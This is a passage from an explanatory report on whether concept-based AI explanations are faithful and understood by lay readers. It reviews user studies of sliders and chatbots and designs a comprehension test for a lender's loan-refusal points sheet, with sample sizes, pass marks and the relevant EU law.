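The average overlap was 0.48, even though near-synonyms counted as matches. For two lists of equal length, that means about 65% of the concepts in one had a counterpart in the other, so roughly a third of the vocabulary depended on which run the developer used. A newer language model might be more consistent, and fixing the random settings would make a run repeatable, but the resulting list could still be missing concepts.

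Accuracy is a poor guide to which list of concepts is better. Shi and colleagues' model correctly identified 81.7% of photos from 1,000 classes using 4,751 concepts, and 81.5% when retrained with a random 3,000 of them. A developer who checked only accuracy could remove a concept that readers needed without noticing.

Even a very long list can be too general. A version of the model with a fixed list of 15,000 everyday concepts identified 36.3% of birds, compared with 62.3% for CLIP, the image-and-text model it was built on. Shi and colleagues suggest that the list may lack the details that separate similar species. A list written by a language model is even less likely to include a spurious cue such as a scanner mark, because the language model draws on what people write about hip fractures, and the mark is particular to one hospital's x-rays.

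A concept can be on the list without having been checked in every photo. For each training photo, Shi and colleagues had an object detector look only for the concepts written for that photo's class, and the main version of their model treated all others as absent. When people examined a sample of unchecked concepts to which a model responded strongly, they judged 72.9% of them to be visible in the photo. The researchers now recommend treating unchecked concepts as unknown. The detector was also unreliable for anything beyond objects. Given a phrase such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and a false alternative such as "dog resting beside a frisbee", it chose the true one only 53.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing and 82.6% for GPT-4o. A reader would naturally take the first phrase to mean that the model recognised a jump, but the label behind it indicated little more than the presence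 of a dog and a frisbee.

Some machine-written concepts cannot be visible in the photos they are meant to describe. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) collects examples from published lists for bird photos, including "loud, rasping voice", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse". The original researchers' filters had missed these. A photo has no sound, so a score called "loud, rasping voice" must track something else, perhaps the look of noisy birds. Someone who saw that concept in a bird app's explanation would reasonably think the app had heard the bird.

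Ready-made general lists may be the better choice for ordinary photos. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), four image models were 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate with these lists than with lists written by a language model. But the bird result shows how badly a general list can do on a specialised task. The comparison also did not test which lists readers understood better.

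### Does it help to report the unexplained share?

A developer could report how much of the model's behaviour the listed concepts fail to account for. Some methods already compute a remainder. According to Kumar and Ahuja, three of the seven methods they tested make their totals match the model's output by adding a component that has no interpretation and cannot be shown to users. A developer could still show users the size of this component.

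"Unexplained share" has several meanings. In the hip example, a rule that predicts "fracture" whenever the bone is thin matches the model's output on 800 of the 1,000 x-rays, which leaves 20% unexplained. Correcting for the half that a coin toss would match raises the unexplained share to 40%. Thin bone also leaves unexplained 64% of the variation in the model's output and 72% of the information in it. All four figures describe the same explanation, so a developer can make it look better by reporting only the 20%.

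A large unexplained share is a warning that the list is missing something. A small one is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because it shows only that the listed concepts can be used to predict the model's outputs on these x-rays. In the example, thin bone predicts 80% of the outputs but plays no part in producing them. If every patient with a scanner mark had thin bones and nobody else did, the unexplained share would be zero by every measure and the explanation would still be false. The share should therefore be measured on x-rays that break the usual pattern, such as those of patients with thin bones taken on the fixed scanner, where the rule about thin bone would fail every time.

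Lay readers may also misread the figure. They could take "This explanation matches the model 80% of the time" to mean that thin bone made up 80% of the decision, or that the diagnosis has an 80% chance of being right. When Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants chose how many concepts they wanted, some wrote that a small gain in correctness did not justify a longer list. This shows that they could compare explanations, but judging what one explanation leaves out is harder. A sentence about what the explanation may have missed would probably be more useful to the patient than a percentage: "We checked only features of the bone. The model may also have responded to how the x-ray was taken."

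## Do readers understand more when they can ask questions or correct the concepts?

If a patient reads that a model may also have responded to how her x-ray was taken, she will want to know whether it did. She can't find out from a fixed explanation, but some systems let readers ask questions or change the concept scores. Evidence on whether this improves understanding is mixed, and most of it comes from studies of explanations that don't use concepts.

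### What a reader can learn by changing a score

In a concept bottleneck model, a person can overwrite a concept score, and the model then recomputes its output. Researchers call this an intervention. Suppose a lender's model scores three concepts from 0 to 1 and refuses a loan if the following total is above 0:

refusal score = 4 × missed payments + 2 × short job history − 3 × savings − 1

An applicant has scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the lender gives her a slider for each.

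| What she changes | Refusal score | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7 | Refuse |
| Missed payments to 0 | −0.9 | Accept |
| Short job history to 0 | 1.1 | Refuse |
| Savings to 1 | 1.2 | Refuse |
| Short job history to 0 and savings to 1 | −0.4 | Accept |

She learns that a score of 0 for missed payments would reverse the decision by itself, while job history and savings would both have to change to reverse it. She couldn't have learned this from a list of the three concepts. But if the screen shows only "refuse" or "accept", she will see no effect when she changes just her job history or just her savings, and she may wrongly conclude that the model ignores them.

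The new output comes from the model itself, so it reflects the model's actual final step, whereas a fitted formula can get that step wrong. However, the sliders show only how the model uses a score, not how it arrived at that score. If the applicant's postcode raised her score for missed payments, the reader couldn't learn this from the sliders.

Leakage can also cause a sensible correction to make a correct prediction wrong. In the finch example, a reader who sees that the belly is obviously yellow but has a score of 0.72 might raise the score to 1. The final layer then computes 40 × 1 − 30 = 10, and the model changes its correct prediction of "marsh finch" to "hill finch".

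Developers can now offer interventions on other models too. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues describe a way to intervene on a network that has already been trained, using a small set of examples labelled with concepts.

### What happened when people got the sliders

Koh and colleagues showed that concept bottleneck models became more accurate when a program replaced wrong concept scores with correct ones. In work presented in July 2025, Furby and colleagues gave people sliders to change the scores themselves.

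The 104 blackjack players in their lay study each played 15 games and got a model's advice from the second game on. One model's advice matched a strategy guide 98.9% of the time in testing. The researchers had trained the other model on cards with a different design for aces and sevens, which cut its accuracy to 81.3%. The study had eight groups of about 13 people, and the table shows how often they chose the best move.

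| What people saw | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, concepts and sliders: people who used the sliders | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Move, concepts and sliders: people who didn't | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| The same plus heatmaps: people who used the sliders | 83.4% | 86.6% |
| The same plus heatmaps: people who didn't | 83.4% | 83.5% |

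Concepts alone improved accuracy by about 5 points on average. The evidence is weak because the groups were small and the reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. Sliders had no clear further benefit. Only 23 of the 52 people who had sliders used them, making about 60 moves in total. Because people chose whether to use them, those who did may have differed from the rest to begin with.

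Furby and colleagues also report that intervening increased agreement with the model from 77.1% of moves to 86.7%. But the higher figure counts a move as agreement if it matched any output the model gave while the person was adjusting the sliders, and trying more settings gave a person more chances to match. Agreement with the model's original suggestion was 76.7% when people intervened and 77.1% when they didn't, so the sliders may not have changed anyone's mind.

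### Why did people who intervened give lower ratings?

On a scale from 1 to 5, the lay participants gave an average rating of 4.18 to the statement that they understood the explanations. Yet people advised by the accurate model followed its original suggestion on only 80% of moves, although following it every time would probably have made them right on about 99%.

This mismatch doesn't prove that they misunderstood the model. A player can understand why the model recommends standing on 16 and still prefer to take another card. The ratings are the weaker evidence, because people who had seen only suggested moves, without explanations, rated their understanding of the explanations at 4.08 and 4.15.

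People who used the sliders gave the explanations an overall score of 0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for all lay participants. Furby and colleagues also report scores for people who had sliders but didn't use them. That column is probably a copying error, because it repeats another group's scores in every row. The other averages imply that people who didn't use their sliders gave an overall score of about 0.79.

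The two groups said they understood the explanations about equally well (4.13 and roughly 4.15). But slider users agreed less with the statement that they had found no inconsistencies, rating it 2.96, compared with about 3.89 for the others.

The sliders may have confused people. If each card total had its own slider, a player who wanted advice for 17 instead of 16 had to lower one slider and raise another, and between those steps the model was scoring a hand with two totals or none. But slider users may also have noticed real faults, since about two-thirds of the interventions were on the inaccurate model. Someone who notices that a model behaves oddly has learned something about it, even if she likes the explanation less. To distinguish these two possibilities, the researchers would have had to ask people to predict the model's next suggestion, but they did not.

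Most interventions also had no visible effect on the advice. Only 29 of the 243 changes that lay participants made altered the suggested move.

The expert study had a similar result. The 12 dermatology specialists each judged whether ten images of skin marks showed melanoma or a harmless growth, with help from a model that was right on 70% of those images. The seven who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, and the other five were right 78.0% of the time. The slider changes mostly maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept scores, but they generally didn't improve the model's diagnoses.

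The specialists agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 65.6% of the images where they intervened and 81.8% of the rest. Furby and colleagues suggest that intervening brought the specialists' trust closer to the model's true accuracy of 70%. It seems at least as likely that they moved the sliders when they already disagreed with the model. A specialist could also agree with the model 70% of the time and still judge its answers poorly. On ten images, for example, they could accept all three of the model's wrong answers and reject three of its seven right ones.

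### Choosing questions from a list

A reader can learn the same things by asking "What happens if this changes?" as by moving a slider. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues tested whether people learn more when they can choose such questions themselves. In April 2024, they recruited 200 people through Prolific and showed them a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age and occupation.

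Participants first judged ten people's incomes from common sense alone. They then studied the model's predictions for ten similar people. One group got a report with all the explanations, while the other clicked on preset questions, such as which attributes mattered most, and read the answers in a chat window. Finally, in a forward prediction test, everyone predicted the model's output for the original ten people without help. The common-sense round showed that the two groups started out about equal.

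The group that chose its questions did better (p = 0.004). Mindlin and colleagues don't report the size of the effect, but their test statistic implies that a random member of this group would beat a random member of the report group about 65% of the time, a moderate advantage over the 50% that would mean no difference. The groups did not differ reliably in confidence or in how well they thought they understood the model.

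The figures cover only 107 of the 200 people. Some of the others had failed attention checks or rushed. The researchers also removed people who justified their predictions with "work-life balance", a decoy attribute filled with random values that the explanations always ranked last. These people may have been inattentive or may not have understood the explanations, so those who remained probably understood more than the public would.

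Among people who could choose their questions, those who asked more about particular attributes predicted the model better (a correlation of 0.51), though keener people may both ask more and predict better. The best performers typically began by asking which attributes mattered most, and they often asked what would happen if one attribute changed. Yet both the best and worst performers rated this what-if question as the least useful. A developer who removed low-rated questions might remove the one that taught people most.

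Age and occupation, like glucose, are inputs, not concepts, so the result should apply best to concept bottleneck models, which can answer what-if questions exactly, when their concepts have everyday names. It may not apply to technical terms. A pilot with 80 computer science students used medical data, and some students had to look up the feature names or guess.

### Talking freely to a chatbot

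*Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) let people ask whatever they liked. The 60 participants, mostly students and staff at one university, were not AI experts and came from fields such as business, biology and psychology. Each saw an explanation that marked the parts of a photo that most influenced an image classifier's output. A third could discuss it with a chatbot trained for the purpose, a third could discuss it with LLaVA-1.5, the general model the chatbot was built on, and the rest reread the material for 15 minutes.

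Before and after, participants compared three classifiers that had given the same labels to the same photos. They had to pick the most accurate one from the explanations alone, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The table averages the published results for the four explanation methods.

| Group | Right choices, before and after | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7), before and after |
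|---|---|---|
| Trained chatbot | 46% → 67% | 3.9 → 5.2 |
| General chatbot | 46% → 54% | 3.9 → 4.7 |
| Rereading | 45% → 47% | 4.2 → 4.1 |

The difference in improvement between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.007) and large by the usual conventions (partial eta squared of about 0.18). Its true size is uncertain because each group had 20 people.

The test also measured a narrow kind of understanding. Zhang and colleagues chose photos for which the better classifiers had more sensible explanations, ones that highlighted the animal's distinctive features rather than the background, so people could do well by learning to pick the explanation that looked most reasonable. This strategy would fail if an explanation were misleading, and the researchers acknowledge that explanations of this kind are not always faithful.

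Nearly half of the 358 questions people asked were about the explanation they were shown, such as what the colours meant. With named concepts, people wouldn't need to ask some of these questions but would ask others, like the bird app user's question about whether a weight of 1.7 is good.

### Does a fluent answer add understanding or only confidence?

The general chatbot produced about 60% of the trained chatbot's gain in self-rated understanding but less than 40% of its gain in right choices. Three annotators checked 30 answers from each chatbot and judged about 72% of the general chatbot's answers factually correct, compared with 83% of the trained one's. The groups are too small to rely much on the exact figures, but people evidently felt they had learned a good deal from the general chatbot despite its frequent errors.

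*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a larger gap in a test where 28 volunteers predicted the yes-or-no answers of GPT-4, by then an old model. A volunteer might see GPT-4's answer to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and have to predict its answer for a sports car. The volunteers predicted first without help, then again after seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

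| | Without the explanation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions (guessing gives 50%) | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The gain in accuracy was about 15 predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Some of the rise in confidence may come from thinking about the same question twice, since the explanation always came second. But if thinking about it again had taught people much about GPT-4, their predictions should have improved too.

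The volunteers' comments show that an explanation tended to help when it stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the new question. An explanation that was only plausible could mislead people. One volunteer reasoned that because the explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive detail that didn't determine the answer, and say that such details led some people to abandon a correct prediction.

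In this case it is hard to tell whether the reader misunderstood the explanation or the explanation was wrong. A language model writes an explanation of its answer the same way it writes any other text, so the explanation may not describe how the model reached the answer.

AI models would have been misleading substitutes for the volunteers. When Hong and Roth had two AI judges make the predictions, the explanations raised the stronger judge's accuracy by about 15 points and the weaker one's by about 30. The judges could decline to guess, so some of their gain may have come from answering more often.

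*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that adding text from a language model to seven kinds of explanatory display raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and perceived trust by 0.26. People who had seen fewer such explanations before gained more, but they are also the least able to notice a mistake in the text.

Overconfidence matters most when people act on the AI's advice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a language model gave a correct answer without citing sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with it from 67.2% to 78.2%. But explanations also made people more likely to accept wrong answers and less likely to ask follow-up questions, which are the main advantage of a conversation.

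A chatbot may still have these problems even if it bases its answers on real calculations about the model. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested a chatbot of this kind. The study's 306 participants, more than three-quarters of whom had no background in machine learning, decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy, with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. One group could question an assistant based on GPT-4, which could rerun the loan model with changed values or look up which factors mattered most.

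People who used this assistant ended up agreeing with the model on 89% of decisions, compared with 74% for people who saw its advice without any explanation. Their decisions were right 63% of the time, compared with 62% for the advice-only group. They spent 62 minutes on the study, almost three times as long as that group.

In their abstract, He and colleagues say that conversation can improve understanding, but their test found no reliable advantage over an ordinary dashboard with the same kinds of explanation. On the one objective measure, people with the GPT-4 assistant did significantly worse than people with the dashboard or with simpler button-based chatbots. That measure compared the three factors that had most influenced a person's decision with the model's own ranking, so it partly tested whether people had adopted the model's reasons rather than whether they knew them. The researchers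 added the GPT-4 group after planning the main experiment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

An assistant for loan applicants could rerun the model and state the limits of its answer, as the *Explanation Navigator* chatbot did with some success. The loan assistant might say, "The model would still have refused you if your job history had been longer. I can't tell you whether your postcode affected your score for missed payments."

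## How would one test an explanation before giving it to the public?

Before a lender sends explanations to thousands of applicants, it can test how a few hundred people interpret them. The test below uses an invented loan model and three concepts: "stable income", "recent missed payments" and "high existing debt". The lender first checks the explanation against the model, then tests how readers interpret it.

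The model is a neural network that takes 60 items from an application and a credit record and outputs "accept" or "refuse". The lender has fitted a points formula to its outputs, much like the bedroom formula, and prints it on a sheet for each refused applicant:

> Every application starts with 1 point.
>
> - Stable income (you earned money from work in each of the past 12 months): **+2**
> - Recent missed payments (a loan or card payment was more than 30 days late in the past 12 months): **−4**
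> - High existing debt (loan and card repayments take more than 40% of your monthly income): **−2**
>
> The model usually accepts applications with a total above 0. Your total is 1 + 2 − 4 − 2 = −3.
>
> The model also uses other information, which can change the result. It does not use your nationality. It scores couples who apply together in the same way.

### Does the sheet match the model?

The lender takes 1,000 past applications, changes one thing in each and reruns the model, as Sixt and colleagues did with their invented animals.

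| Change | Result if the sheet is right | What another result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the late payments | The model now accepts most refused applicants who have a stable income | Late payments matter less than the sheet implies, or the model gets the same information elsewhere |
| Make a payment 25, 30 or 35 days late | The score drops after 30 days | The definition doesn't fit what the model computes |
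| Change only the postcode | Few decisions change | The sheet leaves out something that decides some cases |

Some items have to change together. If the credit record also contains a rating that fell because of the late payments, deleting the late payments but keeping the lower rating produces an applicant who could not exist, and the model's output for her means little. The lender should test the deletion both with and without restoring the rating. If the model accepts her only when the rating is restored, it was using the rating.

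The second row will probably cause trouble. Neural networks tend to respond gradually, so a payment 28 days late may count almost as much as one 32 days late. An applicant who paid 28 days late would then understand the definition but still wrongly conclude that her late payment made no difference. Testing on readers would not fix this, so the lender would have to change the definition or the model.

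Once the sheet has passed, a wrong prediction is easier to interpret. Suppose a reader predicts "accept" for a new applicant, but the model's output is "refuse". If the points on the sheet also come to "accept", she read the sheet correctly and the sheet was wrong. If they come to "refuse", she misread it. The reading test should therefore use only applicants for whom the points and the model give the same result, and the lender should report separately how often the results differ.

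### Eighteen questions

Readers keep the sheet in front of them, as a real applicant would. For each question they choose "yes", "no", "can't tell from the sheet" or "I don't know". The first nine questions are about the sheet. "The applicant" means the person whose total is −3.

| Kind | Question | Right answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | A freelance translator has earned money every month for two years. Does she have a stable income? | Yes | "No": the reader takes "stable" to mean a permanent job |
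| Word meaning | A man paid his electricity bill two months late. Is that a recent missed payment? | No | "Yes": the reader uses the everyday meaning |
| Word meaning | A woman repays €700 a month on her loans. Does she have high existing debt? | Can't tell | "Yes" or "no": the reader judges the amount without knowing her income |
| Stated content | Do recent missed payments cost more points than high existing debt? | Yes | "No": the reader misreads the numbers |
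| Stated content | Did a stable income count against the applicant? | No | "Yes": the reader takes everything listed as a reason for refusal |
| Stated content | Was the applicant late with more than one payment? | Can't tell | "Yes": the reader relies on the plural in the name. "No": the reader relies on "a payment" in the definition |
| Unspecified information | Does the model score couples in the same way? | Yes | "Can't tell": the reader overlooked the sentence or overuses this option |
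| Unspecified information | Would savings of €5,000 have helped the applicant? | Sheet A: no. Sheet B: can't tell | On sheet B, "yes" or "no": the reader fills the gap with what she knows about banks |
| Unspecified information | Will this refusal lower the applicant's score next time? | Sheet A: can't tell. Sheet B: no | On sheet A, "yes" or "no": the same error |

Half the readers get sheet A, which has the extra sentence "The model does not use your savings", and the other half get sheet B, which has "The model does not use earlier refusals" instead. The lender must check both sentences against the model, like the rest of the sheet.

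The other nine questions are about the model. The points behind each right answer are in brackets.

| Kind | Question | Right answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction | A new applicant has a stable income, high existing debt and no missed payments. Is the model likely to accept? | Yes (1) | "No": the reader thinks one bad mark is enough for refusal |
| Forward prediction | Another has a stable income, a recent missed payment and little debt. Is it likely to accept? | No (−1) | "Yes": the reader sets one good mark against one bad and ignores the points |
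| Forward prediction | A third has high existing debt, no missed payments and an unknown work history. Is it likely to accept? | Can't tell (1 or −1) | "Yes" or "no": the reader assumes something about the income |
| Effect of a change | The applicant's late payments are now all over a year old, and nothing else has changed. Is the model likely to accept? | Yes (1) | "No": the reader thinks every bad mark must go |
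| Effect of a change | Instead, the applicant pays off most of the debt. Is it likely to accept? | No (−1) | "Yes": the reader thinks removing any listed reason reverses the decision |
| Effect of a change | Instead, the applicant pays everything on time for six months. Is it likely to accept? | Can't tell | "Yes": the reader takes good behaviour as enough. "No": the reader assumes the late payment will still count |
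| What the model relies on | The model accepted someone with high existing debt. Can debt still lead to a refusal? | Yes | "No": the reader expects a factor to have no exceptions |
| What the model relies on | Does the model use nationality? | No | "Yes": the reader trusts an earlier belief over the sheet |
| What the model relies on | Does the model use the applicant's postcode? | Can't tell | "No": the reader takes an unlisted factor to be an unused one |

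For each kind of question, the right answer is "yes" once, "no" once and "can't tell" once. Someone who gives the same answer throughout scores 6 out of 18, and someone who never chooses "can't tell" scores at most 12. Readers who dislike that option therefore lose marks on every kind of question, not just on questions about unspecified information, as in the study by Xuan and colleagues. The two sheets give a further check because the savings question has the same wording but a different right answer on each. If readers choose "can't tell" equally often with both sheets, they haven't noticed whether the sentence is there. "I don't know" is never the right answer, so a reader who chooses it out of confusion gets no credit for recognising a limit.

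Multiple-choice questions can only catch errors that somebody expected. The preview of ANSI's *American National Standard Criteria for Safety Symbols* (2011), the main US standard for warning pictures, discourages them because they limit the range of answers. The lender should therefore begin with open questions. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 2019) published a test of safety symbols that asked what each symbol meant, what to do in response, and what could happen to someone who didn't. For the loan sheet, these become "Why did the lender refuse this application?", "What would you do next?" and "What do you expect to happen then?" Two people score the answers separately, using a list of acceptable answers prepared beforehand, and discuss their disagreements.

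### What should the sheet have to beat?

Most people know that lenders dislike missed payments, so they may score well without learning much from the sheet. To check this, the lender randomly assigns people to four groups. The first gets the real sheet, the second only the decision, the third example cases, and the fourth a sheet with the points for missed payments and debt swapped. People who see only the decision could reasonably answer "can't tell" to almost every question, so the groups need a separate set of questions in which everyone reads full descriptions of new applicants and has to choose "accept" or "refuse".

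The choice of applicants matters a great deal. The three concepts can occur in eight combinations, and the sheet already shows one. Someone who has never seen the sheet might assume that the model refuses anyone with a bad mark and accepts everyone else. She would be right about six of the other seven combinations, or 86%. Only two combinations separate her from both a reader of the real sheet and a reader of the shuffled one:

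| Basis for the prediction | Stable income and high debt | Stable income and a missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Real sheet, read correctly | Accept (right) | Refuse (right) |
| Common sense: any bad mark means refusal | Refuse (wrong) | Refuse (right) |
| Shuffled sheet, read correctly | Refuse (wrong) | Accept (wrong) |

The group that sees only the decision shows how well people can predict using common sense alone. If this group predicts as well as the group with the real sheet, the sheet has not improved people's predictions.

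The group with example cases shows whether people need the concepts at all. This group might see 12 past applications with the model's decisions, chosen so that every combination occurs at least once. Reading them should take about as long as reading the sheet. Sixt and colleagues similarly showed every group the same number of images. They also point out that ordinary users discovered that Twitter's image-cropping program favoured white people, just by looking at what it did. If examples work as well as points, the lender may still prefer the sheet because it is shorter or doesn't expose other customers' details, but the lender can't claim that the concepts improved prediction.

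The shuffled sheet rules out the effect of a neat layout. It takes off 2 points for missed payments and 4 for high debt, so the applicant's total is still −3 and the refusal still seems to make sense. If people rate this sheet as highly as the real one, the ratings don't depend on whether the explanation is true. If they also predict equally well, neither group was using the points. Earlier studies cited by Xuan and colleagues used "placebic" explanations, which contain no useful information, to study trust. A shuffled sheet goes further by giving false information, so the lender must tell participants about it afterwards and never try it on real applicants.

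### How many people?

Suppose 60% of people with only the decision predict one of the telling cases correctly, and the lender wants to detect a rise to 75% among people with the real sheet. The usual calculation is:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, which is the chance that the test would show a difference if the sheet made none. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of this size. The middle term reflects how much right-or-wrong answers vary between people. So the lender needs about 150 people in each group, or 600 in all. Detecting a rise to 67.5% would require about 640 people per group.

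These figures are for one right-or-wrong answer per person. If each person predicts several cases and the lender compares average scores, 150 people are enough, and fewer may be. But the lender can't count 150 people with four answers each as 600 people, because someone who misunderstands the points will probably get several answers wrong.

Comparing the real sheet with each of the other three also increases the risk of a false alarm. The lender can either name one main comparison in advance or use a stricter significance level for all three. The stricter level raises the required sample to about 200 per group.

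### Finding readers and trying out the questions

The most detailed official advice comes from medicine. Companies that sell medicines in the EU have to consult patients about the leaflet in the box. The European Commission's 2009 guideline on these leaflets, republished by Kosovo's medicines agency, AKPPM (2025), advises companies to leave doctors, nurses and pharmacists out of these consultations, and to include people who find written information difficult or who don't use written documents at work. The lender should likewise leave out bank staff and people who build AI models. Because online panels attract people who are comfortable reading on a screen, it should also recruit at places such as libraries and debt advice centres.

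Testing an explanation on specialists can make it look much clearer than it is to the public. *Introducing the pictogram-based ocular motor and visual-perceptual symptom scale*, a study from 2025, asked people to match ten pictures of eye symptoms to descriptions. All ten pictures reached 85% correct matches among 112 specialists, but only three did among 62 other people.

A short reading test measures reading level better than years of schooling do. The lender could reserve a third of the places for weaker readers and report their results separately. But each group would then have only 50 weaker readers, and a comparison that small would detect a true rise from 60% to 75% less than 40% of the time. If weaker readers are the main concern, the lender needs about 150 of them per group.

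The lender should also repeat at least the word-meaning questions in every language it uses. The leaflet guideline normally accepts a test in one language followed by a careful review of the translations, and warns that literal translation can produce unnatural phrases. Testing in only one language is riskier for a concept explanation, because it depends heavily on a few short names. In German, "festes Einkommen" is a natural translation of "stable income", but it could suggest a fixed salary and lead freelancers to think it excludes them.

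A pilot with three to six people is enough to find questions that don't work. The guideline then recommends interviewing people in groups of ten, revising the leaflet between groups and never testing the same person twice. It also advises wording the questions differently from the leaflet, so that people can't answer by matching phrases. Several rounds may be necessary; Sixt and colleagues ran more than ten pilots before their main study. If the lender rewrites the sheet after the main test, the results apply only to the old version.

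Readers should rate their confidence in each test answer from 0 to 100, so that the lender can first fix the errors that readers were most confident about.

Applicants may also act on an explanation months after reading it, for example when a late payment turns a year old. The lender should therefore invite participants back after about four weeks and ask similar questions about new applicants, first from memory and then with the sheet. People who do badly from memory but well with the sheet need only keep the letter. If a quarter of participants don't return, the lender has to start with 200 per group to keep 150. Those who return may be the more careful readers, so the lender should compare their first scores with those of the people who dropped out.

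### What counts as a pass?

The lender should also set a pass mark before seeing the results, because an explanation can be a significant improvement over common sense and still not be good enough. If the share of correct predictions rises from 60% to 75%, a quarter are still wrong.

In the leaflet guideline's example of a suitable test, 90% of participants must find the information and 90% of those must show that they understand it. That comes to 81%, or about 16 of 20 people, for each question. Companies may not average the results across questions. This rule also makes sense for the loan sheet, because if 95% of readers answered each of 17 questions correctly and only 40% did so for the last one, the average would still be 92%.

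Twenty people are enough to find serious problems but not to measure understanding precisely. If only 70% of the public understood a point, at least 16 people in a random group of 20 would still answer correctly about 24% of the time. Guessing also raises scores on the loan quiz, which offers three plausible options, while leaflet readers answer in their own words. If 80% know the answer and the rest guess among the three options, about 87% will be right. So a lender that wants to match the leaflet standard should require 87% of people to answer each quiz question correctly.

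According to CPSC, the ANSI standard for safety symbols requires at least 85% of people to understand a symbol correctly and fewer than 5% to make a "critical confusion". In the CPSC test, scorers counted an answer as a critical confusion if it was the opposite of the intended meaning or could lead to dangerous behaviour. For example, many people thought that a warning about breathing in toxic vapour was about drinking a chemical. Of the 20 symbols tested on 80 adults, only two passed.

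The choice of pass mark makes a large difference. In *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees*, a 2023 study of 22 workplace signs, 13 signs reached the international standard's 67% but only five exceeded 85%. IIID's *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* treats 85% and 5% as a guideline and warns that some messages are very unlikely to meet it. These pass marks are conventions, and a lender could reasonably choose others.

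The separate limit on dangerous misreadings is the more useful idea to borrow. Someone who wrongly thinks a late electricity bill counted against her will probably pay her bills on time, which does her no harm. Someone who wrongly thinks that clearing her debt will get her the loan may spend her savings on it and be refused again. Someone who wrongly concludes that the model doesn't use her postcode may not challenge a decision that discriminates against her neighbourhood. An explanation that 90% of people understand could still be unacceptable if the other 10% make dangerous mistakes like the last two. The lender should list the dangerous answers in advance and add any it finds in replies to "What would you do next?"

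A leaflet test has too few people to show that a dangerous misreading is rare. If none of 20 people makes it, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. If 150 people read the real sheet, the lender can be 95% confident that the rate among the public is below 5% only if no more than two of them misread it that way. Seven would be just under 5% of those tested, but the rate among the public could easily be higher.

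Many explanations would fail such a test. Even the group that got the most help in the *Explanation Navigator* experiment missed more than a third of the questions about unspecified information. If a lender has to explain its refusals while it works on a better sheet, it can use the version with the fewest dangerous misreadings and give applicants the phone number of someone who can answer questions.

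### What does the law require?

In the European Union, an applicant can claim an explanation under two laws. Article 15 of the older one, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind significant decisions that a company makes about them by automated means alone. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that people can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. A company cannot meet this requirement just by sending a complex formula, but it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

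The ruling therefore calls for both faithfulness and comprehension. It might also be a problem for the points sheet, because the lender fitted the points to the network's decisions and the network never adds them up. A statement such as "With no late payments in the past year, the model would have accepted you" is safer if the lender has checked it by rerunning the model on that applicant's data. It also directly gives her the answer to an effect-of-change question.

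The newer right, in Article 86 of the AI Act, covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even when an employee has the final say. People seriously affected by such a decision can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

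Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed many other duties for high-risk systems that summer, but Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, shows no exception for Article 86. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were also postponed, and for credit models they apply only from 2 December 2027. A lender might argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 does not yet apply to any of them. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems on a list that already exists, and that lawmakers could have postponed the article if they had wanted to.

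None of Article 15, the court's ruling or Article 86 requires a comprehension test. For medicines, EU law requires the leaflet to reflect consultations with patients. Companies may choose how to consult them but must give the results to the authorities. The closest equivalent for automated decisions is advice that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018. They suggest that companies unsure whether people can understand their privacy information try it on user panels or test its readability.
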